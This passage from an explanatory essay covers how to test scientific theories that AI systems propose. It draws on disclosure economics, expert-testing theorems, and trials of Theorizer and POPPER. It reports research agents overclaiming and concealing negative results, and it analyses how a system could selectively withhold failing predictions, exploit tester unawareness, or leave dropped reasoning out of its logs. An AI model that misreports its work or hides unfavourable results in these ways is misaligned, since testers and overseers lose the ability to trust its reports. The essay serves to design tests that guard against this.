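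The researchers ran this game with eleven language models, which stated a guess before each test. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that violated it, with between about one and seven violations for every ten that fitted. The models that proposed more violations also found the rule more often. When the researchers prompted the models to consider opposites or counterexamples, the average success rate rose from 42 to 56 per cent.

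These were older models, and a triple that fits the guess can still be a risky test if the true rule is narrower than the guess. But nobody rewarded the models for having their first guess accepted. They did better by discarding wrong guesses, yet they still chose tests that those guesses would probably survive.

Evidence about research agents in general is mixed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents on 100 research tasks and found overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78 per cent of its analyses. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two projects in detail and found that the agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of eleven people surveyed had expected the agent to cherry-pick or manipulate its analyses. Two projects are too few to outweigh the other findings, but they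 suggest that selective reporting isn't inevitable.

A good record can also be hard to interpret. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents recorded the probability they assigned to each hypothesis before and after testing it. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up classed as supported. The agents may have judged those hypotheses well, or chosen tests that the hypotheses were bound to pass.

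### When silence counts as bad news

A tester might let the system choose which predictions to expose and treat every missing one as a probable failure. Economists have worked out when this kind of inference is reasonable. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyers do, and shows that they will assume anything he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar conclusion in the same year.

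CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the reasoning for companies deciding what to tell investors, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose the tester wants to know whether L carries the four genes in order. The system's evidence puts the probability at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the tester considers these values equally likely. The system can show its evidence or withhold it, but can't forge it.

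1. If the tester treated silence as average evidence, worth 0.5, a system with 0.7 or 0.9 would do better to show what it has.
2. The tester can therefore infer that a silent system has 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which average 0.3.
3. A system with 0.5 now gains by speaking, so the average for silence falls to 0.2.
4. A system with 0.3 then gains by speaking too, and only a system with 0.1 has nothing to gain.

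Economists call this process unravelling. At the end of it, the tester can read silence as the worst possible news.

As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains, the argument holds only if disclosure takes no effort or expense and the audience knows that the sender has the information. An AI system nearly meets the first condition because it can write out another prediction with almost no effort. A human theorist, by contrast, could plausibly say that there was no time to derive more.

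The condition about knowledge is the weak point. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that unravelling stops early if silence might mean ignorance. Suppose the tester thinks there is an even chance that the system never considered the gene order in L, in which case the tester's estimate would stay at 0.5. A system with evidence of 0.1 or 0.3 can now stay silent and pass for an ignorant one. Each of those two cases has a probability of 0.1, so the tester's estimate on hearing nothing is

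(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.41

A system whose evidence gives the prediction a 0.5 or higher chance of success still does better by reporting than by staying silent. But a system whose evidence shows that the prediction will almost certainly fail can stay silent and get nearly the same estimate as one that has never looked for evidence.

Dye's audience knows which question went unanswered, but someone testing an AI system's theory may not. The theory may have thousands of consequences, and the tester will have thought of only a few. If the tester never realized that the theory implies anything about L, they won't notice when the system leaves that prediction out. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) analyses a similar problem in contracts, and includes a case where an informed party profits by leaving the other side unaware of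 a possibility. A system that is better at deriving consequences can omit more of them without anyone noticing.

The tester should also consider how much the system could have checked. According to *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026), a 2025 model by Rappoport shows that an audience responds less favourably to a sender it expects to have more information. Five correct predictions are impressive from a biologist who could have worked out six, but the same five are much less impressive from a system that could have checked ten thousand against its databases.

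A tester can make silence somewhat informative again by asking specific questions. Before any tests, they could write down 200 questions about L and its relatives and require the AI system to give each one a definite answer or state that the theory implies nothing about it. The system can't claim that it lacked the time to answer. It may be right that the theory implies nothing about many of the questions, so the tester shouldn't treat every missing answer as a failure. But if somebody else can derive a definite answer from the written theory, the system's failure to give one starts to look like evasion.

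### Who should pick the tests

A tester who questions the system learns only about what they thought to ask, so it is better to stop the system from choosing which predictions to expose. There are several ways to do this. Luo and colleagues tested one of them, the disclosure of logs, but the case for the others rests mostly on reasoning.

One remedy is to give the written theory to a second party, either a scientist or a different AI system, and ask it to derive predictions. The second party should look for consequences that would change if a rival claim replaced the theory's core claim, which excludes predictions that rest only on auxiliary assumptions. If it has no access to the databases the first system used, it can't select predictions by checking them there first. The second party may misunderstand the theory, so the first system should be able to object that a prediction doesn't follow.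 But it must object before anyone runs the test, and give a reason that a third reader accepts. Otherwise, it could reject every prediction that failed.

The second party may also be less capable than the system that proposed the theory and miss the theory's most surprising consequences, so the tester should pool both sets of predictions. The tester can also ask the proposing system directly for the results most likely to refute its theory. This takes almost no effort, and Jhaveri and colleagues' results suggest that such prompts help, though they can't make a system reveal something it has learned to withhold.

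Another way is to let a supporter of a rival theory choose the predictions. A biologist who thinks the genes came from the mitochondrion's ancestor has a strong motive to find the test that the vanished-partner theory is most likely to fail, and probably knows the subject well enough to find it. But the rival may choose tests that even a true theory would fail, such as one that relies on badly degraded samples or on the weakest auxiliary assumption in the derivation. The tester can guard against this by requiring both sides to state probabilities first. For example, the rival might choose any prediction that the system gives a probability of at least 0.7 and the rival gives at most 0.1. A failure then counts against the theory, and a success counts heavily for it. If the rival is an AI system, it should come from a different developer and be rewarded for exposing errors, because a second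 copy of the proposing system may avoid the same predictions.

The tester can also draw tests at random from a full list. This requires less expertise, and the system can't prepare for particular tests if the tester draws them after the list is sealed. But the system writes the list, so it can leave predictions out or add safe ones. In the earlier example, a false theory had a 13 per cent chance of passing when the tester drew five predictions from 20. If the system adds 80 more safe predictions, a draw of five will contain no risky ones about 77 per cent of the time, and the false theory's chance of passing rises to 46 per cent. The tester should therefore estimate the risk of each prediction first, discard the safe ones and draw from the rest. When several predictions depend on the same measurement, the tester should group them and draw at most one from each group.

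Finally, the tester can require the developer to hand over the system's logs, which may show predictions that the system derived and then dropped. Luo and colleagues tested how much logs help by asking a language model to find faults in AI-generated research projects. For each of four kinds of fault, they prepared 100 projects with the fault and 100 without, planting some of the faults themselves. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only the finished paper, no better than chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code. It detected 32 per cent of cases of selective reporting of favourable results from the paper alone and 67 per cent with the logs and code, while the rate of false alarms hardly changed.

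That still leaves a third of the cases undetected, even though these systems were not trying to hide anything. Logs contain only what a system wrote down. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which reviews how research agents misreport their work, notes that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. If a system recognises that a line of argument is unpromising, it may never derive the prediction, so there would be nothing in the log to find. Penalising a system for every dropped prediction in its logs could also train it to stop recording them.

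These methods work better together because each makes up for a weakness in another. A tester might pool the predictions of the system and a second party, discard the safe ones, let a rival pick three tests under the agreed limits on probability, and draw two more at random. The tester would then check the logs for any important prediction the system had left out of the pool, and should add it to the tests and ask why it was missing.

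## Whether a system that knows nothing can still pass

A system can hold back the predictions that will fail only if it has some idea which ones they are. A system with no such idea may still pass a serious test. Economists have studied tests of human experts who may be bluffing, and found that a bluffer can pass a surprisingly wide range of them.

*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with an urn that holds balls of up to n colours. Someone will draw one ball. An expert, Bob, may have looked inside the urn or may know nothing about it, and a tester, Alice, can't tell which. She follows Popper and requires Bob to rule out at least one colour, so that the draw can prove him wrong. She pays him a reward u for doing so, and he pays a penalty d if the ball has a colour he ruled out.

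Suppose n = 100, u = 2 and d = 100. If Bob has looked inside, he will rule out the rarest colour, which makes up at most one ball in a hundred. His expected penalty is then at most 1, so he gains at least 1 on average. If he hasn't looked and simply names red, all the balls may turn out to be red, and he would lose 98. But he can also pick one of the hundred colours at random. Whatever the urn holds, the chance that he picks the colour of the drawn ball is 1/100, so his expected gain is

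2 − 100 × 1/100 = 1

in every possible urn. Alice can't tell from the colour he names that he picked it by lot.

Alice could cut the reward to 0.5. An ignorant Bob would then lose 0.5 on average, so he would turn her down. But an informed Bob who had seen equal numbers of all hundred colours would also turn her down, because his expected penalty would be 1 too. Alice can be sure of attracting an informed expert only if the reward u is at least d/n, and with that reward a guesser doesn't lose on average.

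### Why a larger penalty does not help

A single draw gives Alice very little evidence, but Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a longer series of observations would not let her catch a guesser either, even if she could go on observing forever.

In their general model, one of n outcomes occurs in each period. A theory is a function f that takes any finite history of outcomes and gives a probability for each outcome in the next period. It is falsifiable if every history has some continuation to which f gives zero probability. Bob must hand over a complete falsifiable theory before the first outcome and can't revise it later. He receives u at once, and loses d if a history that his theory ruled out ever occurs.

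Bob may choose his theory at random, with odds ζ. The model makes him an extreme pessimist, who judges ζ by his expected payoff under the worst possible sequence of outcomes s:

V(ζ) = the lowest value, over all s, of u − d × P(ζ picks a theory that s refutes)

By the theorem, for any u > 0 and d > 0, some ζ makes V(ζ) greater than zero. So even the most pessimistic and ignorant expert will accept Alice's offer, however small the reward and however large the penalty.

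The proof tells Bob how to do it. Suppose the outcomes are rainy and dry days. He divides the future into blocks of 10 days, 11 days, 12 days and so on. For each block, he tosses a coin once per day, writes down the resulting pattern of rain and dry weather, and declares that this exact pattern will not occur in that block. His theory is falsifiable, since the forbidden pattern could always turn up in the next block. But whatever the weather does, the chance that it ever matches a forbidden pattern is at most

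1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + ... = 1/512

Bob therefore gains on average if the penalty is less than 512 times the reward. If Alice sets a larger penalty, he can start with a longer block. Starting with a 21-day block brings the chance of refutation below one in a million.

### Paying for agreement and charging for failure

Olszewski and Sandroni then asked whether Alice could do better with a different contract. In a verification contract, she may charge Bob a fee when he delivers his theory, but any later payment goes from her to him, when the data agree with the theory. In a refutation contract, she may pay him at the start, but any later payment goes from him to her, when the data go against the theory.

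If payments in the distant future are small, no verification contract separates informed experts from ignorant ones. An expert who would always accept the contract when informed will also accept it when ignorant. Such a contract can't even motivate a pessimistic expert to become informed, because if learning the true probabilities takes any effort, he prefers to stay ignorant and pick a theory at random.

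The proof uses a game in which an opponent picks the data and Bob picks a theory. If Bob knew the odds with which the opponent picked the data, he could report those odds as his theory and do as well as an informed expert. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, then implies that a single method of choosing a theory at random does almost equally well against every possible sequence of data. The theorem requires a kind of continuity in the payoffs, which verification contracts always have. Some refutation contracts lack it, and Alice can exploit that.

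The paper's example uses Popper's swans. Alice pays Bob 0.1 for any theory about the sequence of swan colours they will see. She then uses his theory to calculate a number m such that the theory gives a probability of at most 0.01 to the first non-white swan appearing after m or more white ones. For the theory that each swan has a 0.9 chance of being white, m is 44, because 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097. Bob pays 1 if the first non-white swan appears that late.

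An informed Bob gains at least 0.09 on average. An ignorant Bob can pick theories with a large m, but whatever odds he uses to pick one, there is some number N such that m has at least a 90 per cent chance of being N or less. If the first non-white swan appears after N white ones, he loses at least 0.8 on average, so an ignorant Bob who is pessimistic refuses the contract.

This asymmetry supports Popper's view that refutation teaches more than agreement does, although his own criterion of falsifiability failed to distinguish informed experts from ignorant ones. The swan contract is a weak practical test because a guesser suffers only if a non-white swan appears extremely late, and a less pessimistic guesser would accept the contract. Alice must also be willing to wait forever. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008) that if a test rarely rejects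 a true theory, an ignorant expert can probably avoid rejection until any deadline fixed in advance. For example, if Alice plans to stop after 1,000 swans, Bob can announce that each swan has a 0.9999 chance of being white, which makes his m about 46,000.

### Forecasts for events that never happen

Most forecasters issue one forecast at a time rather than a complete theory, and testers compare these forecasts with what happens. Suppose Alice only requires that Bob's average forecast of rain match the share of rainy days. Bob can keep a running total of his forecasts minus the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. He forecasts certain rain when the total is below zero, certain dry weather when it is above zero, and a 50 per cent chance of rain when it is zero. The total never moves more than 0.5 from zero, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point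 of the true share. The forecasts are useless because they depend only on his past errors.

Calibration is a harder test. It requires, for instance, that rain fall on about 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass this test as well, by randomising. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008). They showed that an ignorant expert who knows the test can pass it if the test rarely rejects a true theory and bases its rejections only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way.

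Alice can avoid this result by demanding the whole theory in advance and using its forecasts for circumstances that haven't arisen. She might count the prediction "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after" against a theory before anyone knows tomorrow's weather. The swan contract also relies on such forecasts, because she can't calculate m without knowing what Bob's theory implies about runs of white swans longer than the one she sees.

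In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test of this kind that a true theory passes with probability one and that no guesser can be confident of passing. It starts with a list of sequences that comes arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. Alice groups each listed sequence with all the sequences that share its first t outcomes, with t large enough that Bob's theory gives the rest of the group almost no probability. She repeats this with ever smaller groups, and rejects the theory if the data fall into a group in every round but are not one of the listed sequences. To choose t, she needs the theory's forecasts along all the listed sequences, nearly all of which will never occur.

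The test shows that manipulation isn't inevitable, but it is of little practical use to Alice. Olszewski and Sandroni did not claim that an ignorant expert would probably fail it or that a theory that passed would be close to the truth, and they did not recommend the test. Their result about deadlines also applies to it.

### Refusing theories that predict too little

All these theorems assume that Alice must be ready to accept any theory that might be true, including the theory that every outcome is equally likely. The urn shows how much depends on this. Suppose she requires Bob to rule out more than one of the hundred colours, with the penalty still at 100:

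| Colours Bob must rule out | Reward needed to attract every informed expert | Chance that a guesser survives the draw | Highest possible likelihood ratio for surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 2 |
| 99 | 99 | 1% | 100 |

A guesser breaks even at each of these rewards, so the contract never deters him. Yet a correct prediction that rules out 99 colours can be strong evidence that Bob looked inside the urn. Alice has to pay as much as 99 only because she wants to attract an expert who has seen equal numbers of every colour and so can't predict the draw better than a guesser. If she is willing to do without that expert, she can offer 10. A guesser would then lose 89 on average, while an expert who had seen that 95 of the 100 balls were red would gain 5.

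Olszewski and Sandroni's *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* contains a more general version of this idea. Alice admits only theories whose forecasts differ enough from 50 per cent, meaning that the average of (p − 0.5)² over m periods exceeds a fixed amount, where p is the forecast probability of rain. She then passes a theory if the observed outcomes were at least K times as probable under it as under coin tossing. This is a likelihood ratio test.

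Bob is unlikely to pass by guessing. There are 2ᵐ possible sequences of m outcomes, and coin tossing gives each a probability of 1/2ᵐ. The probabilities that any one theory gives to these sequences add up to 1, so it can give K/2ᵐ or more to at most 2ᵐ/K of them. If K = 20, a theory passes on at most one sequence in twenty. However Bob randomises, his chance of passing, averaged over all the sequences, is therefore at most 5 per cent. If Bob instead knows every day which kind of weather has an 80 per cent chance, and Alice tests him for 100 days, he passes when the more likely weather occurs on at least 69 of them. This happens more than 99 per cent of the time.

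That 5 per cent is an average, and a guesser may still happen to pick a theory that passes. If Bob lives in a very wet place and predicts rain every day, he will pass without knowing any meteorology. Coin tossing is a poor baseline there, so Alice should use the local frequency of rain instead.

Restricting the admissible theories doesn't always stop a guesser from passing. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) considers theories in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, such as a theory about repeated tosses of a coin with unknown bias. This restriction defeats guessers only if Alice has unlimited data. With finite data, the minimax argument still works because any mixture of such theories is another theory of the same type. The argument fails if Alice excludes forecasts too close to 50 per cent, because an equal mixture of all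 the boldest theories is the theory of a fair coin, which she has excluded.

Another workable restriction is to admit only theories that allow an expert to learn from data and then make accurate predictions. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010), the expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An informed expert passes this test, and an ignorant one can't manipulate it.

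Alice can also start with her own beliefs about how the data arise. The economist Colin Stewart showed that effective testing is then generally possible, provided she accepts a small probability, judged by those beliefs, of failing a true expert.

### Comparing experts with one another

If Alice rejects her only expert, she has to turn to another one or to her own intuition, and *On comparison of expert* (2017) points out that she may never have tested either. Lakatos similarly argued that only a better theory can falsify an existing one. Comparing experts is also much easier than testing one alone. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, with any desired reliability, within a fixed number of periods. To run this test, Alice needs no prior knowledge and no forecasts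 for events that never happen.

Likelihood ratios explain why this is possible. Each day, Alice divides the probability the ignorant expert gave to the actual outcome by the probability the informed expert gave it, and she multiplies the daily results together. If the informed expert's probabilities are correct, this product has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The ignorant expert can avoid falling far behind only by making nearly the same forecasts as the informed expert, and then it hardly matters which of them Alice believes.

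Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explained why adding a second expert changes the test so much. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether the coming season will be wet, with rain on 80 per cent of days, or dry, with rain on 20 per cent. An expert who doesn't know how the coin fell can report the mixture of the two seasons. If Alice has nobody to compare him with, she can't fault him, because the mixture correctly describes how the weather arises. But an expert who knows how the coin fell will soon outperform him.

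The comparison assumes that one of the experts is informed. If neither is, Alice learns only which did less badly. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed checking each expert's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts by the others. If one expert repeatedly forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain on days when another forecasts 30 per cent, at most one of them can be calibrated on those days. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the others do. Even if nobody is informed, several false experts can't all manipulate a similar test at once.

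### Experts who know how to find out

In all of this work, an expert is someone who already knows the probabilities. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (earlier titled "Redeeming Falsifiability?"), Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) instead define an expert as someone who can acquire information that a charlatan can't. Under this definition, the simple contract from the urn example can work after all.

One of their examples has two possible outcomes and two models, each of which gives a different outcome a probability of 3/4. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct model three times out of four. Suppose Bob considers both models equally likely. Without the study, he has a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty, whichever outcome he rules out. With it, he rules out the outcome that the study makes less likely, and his chance of paying falls to 3/8.

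Now suppose the penalty is 100, the study costs 5 and the reward is 45 (my illustrative figures). An expert who runs the study gains 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 on average. A charlatan with the same beliefs can't run it and would lose 5 on average, so he rejects the contract. Experts with other beliefs will also accept, either with the study or without it. A large penalty is useful here because it makes the study worth its cost.

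But a confident charlatan will still accept the contract. If he believes that one outcome has only a 30 per cent chance, he will rule it out and expect to gain 15, even if his belief is groundless. Whitmeyer and Zhang proved that no contract can attract every expert and also repel charlatans regardless of their beliefs, because a charlatan may hold any belief that an expert might. This is a serious limitation for testing language models, which can be confidently wrong. The contract also rewards Bob for knowing the outcome, however he learned it. A system that had found lineage L's genome in a database would count as an expert, even if its theory of the vanished partner was worthless.

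### How much of this applies to an AI system

Bob's trick of forbidding one random weather pattern in a thousand yields only safe predictions, so it would not fool a tester who insists on risky ones. The theorems show that requiring falsifiability alone is not enough, but they don't show that a guesser can pass a test that requires predictions with a low baseline. For example, an AI system that picked a gene order for L at random would nearly always be wrong.

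The models also treat a theory as nothing more than its forecasts, so Alice has nothing else to examine. A tester of an AI-proposed theory can read the derivation and check whether the prediction changes when a rival claim replaces the theory's core claim. A prediction picked at random should fail that check, unless the system has hidden it among the theory's claims. The proofs mostly establish that a successful bluffing strategy exists, and Sandroni and Shmaya note that the proofs don't show how to construct one in practice. Doing so may take a great deal of computation, although that is less of an obstacle for an AI system than for a human.

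A developer can benefit from luck more simply by submitting many theories. In the earlier example, a false theory had about one chance in 860 of getting at least three of five risky predictions right. If a developer submits 1,000 false theories whose results are independent, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Raising the requirement to four of five cuts this to about 3 per cent, but it also lowers a true theory's chance of passing from 94 per cent to 74 per cent. The tester should therefore count every theory that a developer submits and set the requirement accordingly. Charging a deposit that the developer loses if the theory fails would also discourage such submissions.

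The most useful idea to borrow from this literature is to demand the whole theory in advance. Before anyone sequences L, the tester can ask for conditional predictions that cover every possible result. If L has the four genes in order, the system states how likely L's sister lineage is to have them too. If the genes are out of order, it states how likely the breaks are to contain remains of mobile DNA. If the genes are missing, it states which other lineage should have them, and with what probability. For ten yes-or-no results examined in a fixed order, a complete set contains 1,023 forecasts. Few human theorists would agree to write that many, but an AI system could do so in minutes.

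From a complete set, the tester can calculate the probability the theory gives any combination of the ten results. With a similar set from a supporter of a rival theory, the tester also knows the likelihood ratio for every combination before the first test. If the rival's forecasts are correct, the chance that the theory reaches a ratio of K is at most 1/K, however the system chose the theory. The system can't adjust its later forecasts to make up for earlier failures, the way the rain forecaster did with his running total. A specialist can also inspect the forecasts for branches that never happened, and may find that they make no biological sense.

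Finally, Bob's tricks depend on knowing how Alice will test him. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that he can't prepare for every possible test at once, but that choosing a test at random doesn't help her if he knows the odds. A tester can therefore benefit from keeping part of the procedure secret, such as which branches the specialist will inspect or which rival will supply the comparison. A third party should receive a sealed copy of the rules before the system submits its theory, so that the tester can't change them after seeing the results.

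## Running the tests and what AI-proposed theories have scored

Once the submission is in storage, the tester can wait for new papers to check its predictions against, use data that already exist, or pay for a new experiment. For the four genes in lineage L, the tester could wait for somebody to publish L's genome, search public databases for pieces of it, or send a team to collect L and sequence it. These methods differ greatly in cost and in the mistakes they tend to produce.

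| Method | Cost | Speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later papers | About $0.40 per law in AI fees in the largest trial | Quick, once somebody has published a relevant study | The boldest predictions meet no relevant paper, and failures often go unpublished |
| Existing data | Computing time and AI fees | Usually hours | The data contain a real association that a false theory would also lead one to expect |
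| New experiment | Often thousands of dollars or more | Usually weeks to years | A faulty procedure looks like a failed prediction, or a weak comparison looks like a success |

### Backtesting against later papers

In backtesting, researchers build a theory from material up to a cutoff date and score its predictions against results published afterwards. Jansen and colleagues did this on a large scale with Theorizer, in research on AI and language processing, where most papers are free to download. They turned 50 conference papers into 100 requests for a theory. For each request, Theorizer gathered up to 100 papers, and a cheap model extracted the relevant results from each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote theories from these extracts and revised each once. Most theories contained one or two laws, such as the one about simulated characters in tutoring software.

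GPT-4.1's knowledge ended in June 2024, and the papers it received ran to June 2025. Jansen and colleagues reserved papers from July to December 2025 for scoring. They asked for accurate theories in some runs and novel ones in others, and ran each version with and without the earlier papers. The runs produced 2,856 theories, and the project drew on 13,744 source papers.

A language model then derived about five predictions from each law and wrote a four-part record for each. A search tool looked for later papers that might test them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each paper supported a prediction, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The judge made 16,713 comparisons between a law and a paper, covering 4,554 different papers. The score for a prediction was

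precision = supporting papers / (supporting papers + contradicting papers)

and the score for a law was the average over its predictions, leaving out those that no paper had tested. If three papers support a law's first prediction and one contradicts it, one paper supports the second, and none tests the third, the law scores (0.75 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.88.

| Request and source | Precision | Laws with any relevant paper | Predictions with any relevant paper | GPT-4.1's own estimate |
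|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 88% | 45% | 20% | 79% |
| Accurate, with papers | 90% | 51% | 24% | 83% |
| Novel, from memory | 34% | 4% | 1% | 67% |
| Novel, with papers | 61% | 16% | 6% | 76% |

Asking for novelty produced more novel laws. In samples of 100 laws written with access to the papers, a judge model found that 36 per cent of the accuracy-focused laws described an effect missing from those papers, compared with 90 per cent of the novelty-focused ones. But the novelty-focused laws failed much more often in testing. GPT-4.1's estimates of how often predictions would hold were slightly too low for the accuracy-focused laws and far too high for the novelty-focused ones. A developer who relied on those estimates to choose among the novelty-focused laws would have expected roughly three-quarters of their predictions to hold.

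A success rate is evidence of skill only to the extent that it exceeds what a well-informed guesser would achieve, so the lower rate for the novel laws doesn't make them worse evidence. A rate of 61 per cent when the guesser would get 20 is more impressive than 90 per cent when the guesser would get 85. The published scores do not include such a baseline, although a second model that had not seen the laws could have supplied one.

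Later studies tested few of the novel predictions. Of every 100 predictions from the accurate laws written with papers, they tested about 24 and supported roughly 22. Of every 100 from the novel laws, they tested 6 and supported about 4. The other 94 remain untested and may well do worse. Researchers test what they already find worth testing, so the novel predictions they tested were probably among the least surprising. The 34 per cent figure for laws from memory is also uncertain, because it comes from only 34 laws and could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

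The four groups are also not strictly comparable. The laws written with papers benefited from an extra year of research, which may explain part of the rise from 34 to 61 per cent. Jansen and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0 for accurate laws and 1 for novel ones. Some of the novel laws may have failed because of the added randomness.

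All these scores depend on language models, which derived the predictions and judged the papers. The judge could be lenient, as the tutoring example showed. A tester could measure this leniency by reversing the direction of each law and scoring it again. If the judge finds that the same papers support both "A increases B" and "A decreases B", its verdicts are weak evidence for either claim.

Even a perfect judge could only compare a law with the published literature, which favours positive results. *CONFIRM* (2026), which presents a system that checks claims about brain images against data before letting an AI agent report them, gives some idea of how much this can matter. The system's strictest form withheld 59 per cent of the claims that published papers supported, and 87 per cent of those withheld failed to replicate in an independent group of people. So about half of the literature-supported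 claims did not hold up in new data. A judge who had read only the papers would have passed them all, though some may be true, because one group can miss a real effect.

Theorizer's trial tested general laws, unlike most of the experiments below. It tested the explanations behind those laws much less. The tutoring theory, for example, attributes the benefit of extra characters to a sense of company, but students might also do better because more characters give them more hints.

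### POPPER and existing data

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe POPPER, a set of AI agents that tests hypotheses such as "gene A regulates the production of protein B". Nobody can look this up directly in a dataset, so POPPER works through measurable implications:

1. A design agent reads the hypothesis and the column names of the available datasets, but not the data. It proposes something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true, together with a null hypothesis, which says that no such effect exists.
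2. A relevance checker, also a language model, rates how closely the proposed test is tied to the hypothesis and discards weak proposals.
3. An execution agent writes and runs a program that tests the null hypothesis and reports a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running total. It accepts the hypothesis if the total reaches 10. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a limit of three or five.

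An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and each toss scores 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. For a fair coin, the average score is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1. The product of the scores also averages 1, however many tosses there are. It has at most a one in ten chance of reaching 10, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. Six heads in a row give 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4, enough to reject the claim that the coin is fair.

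The limit of one in ten still holds if the tester checks the product after every toss and stops as soon as it reaches 10. But with an ordinary p-value, a tester who keeps going until it falls below 0.1 will reach that threshold far more than 10 per cent of the time, even if there is no effect.

POPPER converts p-values with the formula e = κp^(κ−1), where κ lies between 0 and 1. The figures in the published example fit κ = ½, which gives

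e = 1 / (2√p)

A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to bring the total to 10. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

The example concerns the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein physically bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
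| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do genetic variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's? | Not completed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do people with rare ZAP70 mutations differ in immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

Huang and colleagues list no value for the third test, but their final total implies that it counted as 0.5. The total passed 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

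To measure how often POPPER accepts false hypotheses, the researchers shuffled the columns of each dataset, which removes any relationship between them. They aimed to keep this rate at or below 10 per cent. On hypotheses from published research in six fields, POPPER accepted 10.3 per cent of the false ones and 64 per cent of the true ones. On two sets of hypotheses about immune genes, it accepted 8.2 and 8.5 per cent of the false ones and 58 and 59 per cent of the true ones. When the researchers replaced e-values with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, false acceptances rose to between 17 and 31 per cent.

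Nine computational biologists, who all had doctorates or were working towards them, also tested one set of the gene hypotheses. They did about as well as POPPER but took nearly ten times as long. With so few people, the study could have missed a substantial difference in accuracy.

The limit on errors depends on the null hypothesis of every test being true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. POPPER can't guarantee this, and the second ZAP70 test violates it. ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes are both active mainly in immune cells, so their activity would rise and fall together across tissues with the number of immune cells, even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. Immunologists already knew that ZAP70 helps switch on interleukin-2 production, so the verdict was correct, but the same kind of evidence could support a false hypothesis about another immune gene.

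This is Meehl's crud factor again, and the measured error rates don't reflect it, because shuffling the columns destroyed all such associations. On the gene benchmarks, a true hypothesis was about seven times as likely to pass as a false one, so passing would raise a hypothesis's probability from 5 per cent to about 27 per cent. If false hypotheses in real data pass 30 per cent of the time, a true one is only about twice as likely to pass, and the probability rises to about 9 per cent.

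The relevance checker is the main defence against this, but it is rather lenient. It rated 85 per cent of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while three of the researchers passed 77 per cent. When the researchers removed the checker, false acceptances on the gene hypotheses rose to 34 and 30 per cent. The results also depended heavily on the language model. On one set of gene hypotheses, POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false ones with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and 3 per cent with OpenAI's o1. Stronger models may choose better tests, but they have also been trained on more text about these public datasets, and the proof assumes that their training was independent of the data.

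The name POPPER is slightly misleading, because Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own theory, whereas POPPER is designed to refute the claim that the theory's effect doesn't exist. The procedure can't refute a hypothesis, so one that fails every test is only labelled "unvalidated". *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes something closer to Popper's idea. It discusses one of POPPER's mistakes, in which a statistical association between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in white blood cells looked like evidence of regulation where there was none. It argues that because an agent can easily run another analysis, a claim from existing data should come with the agent's best attempts to refute it. For ZAP70, the agent might compare tissues with equal numbers of immune cells to see whether the association disappears.

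Most of POPPER's predictions carried little risk, because they claimed only that some association exists. The hypotheses were also single claims about a gene or a social trend, with no wider theory behind them. A tester could still use e-values to test a risky prediction from a theory, as long as the null hypothesis is what a serious rival theory predicts.

### When AI judges will not decide

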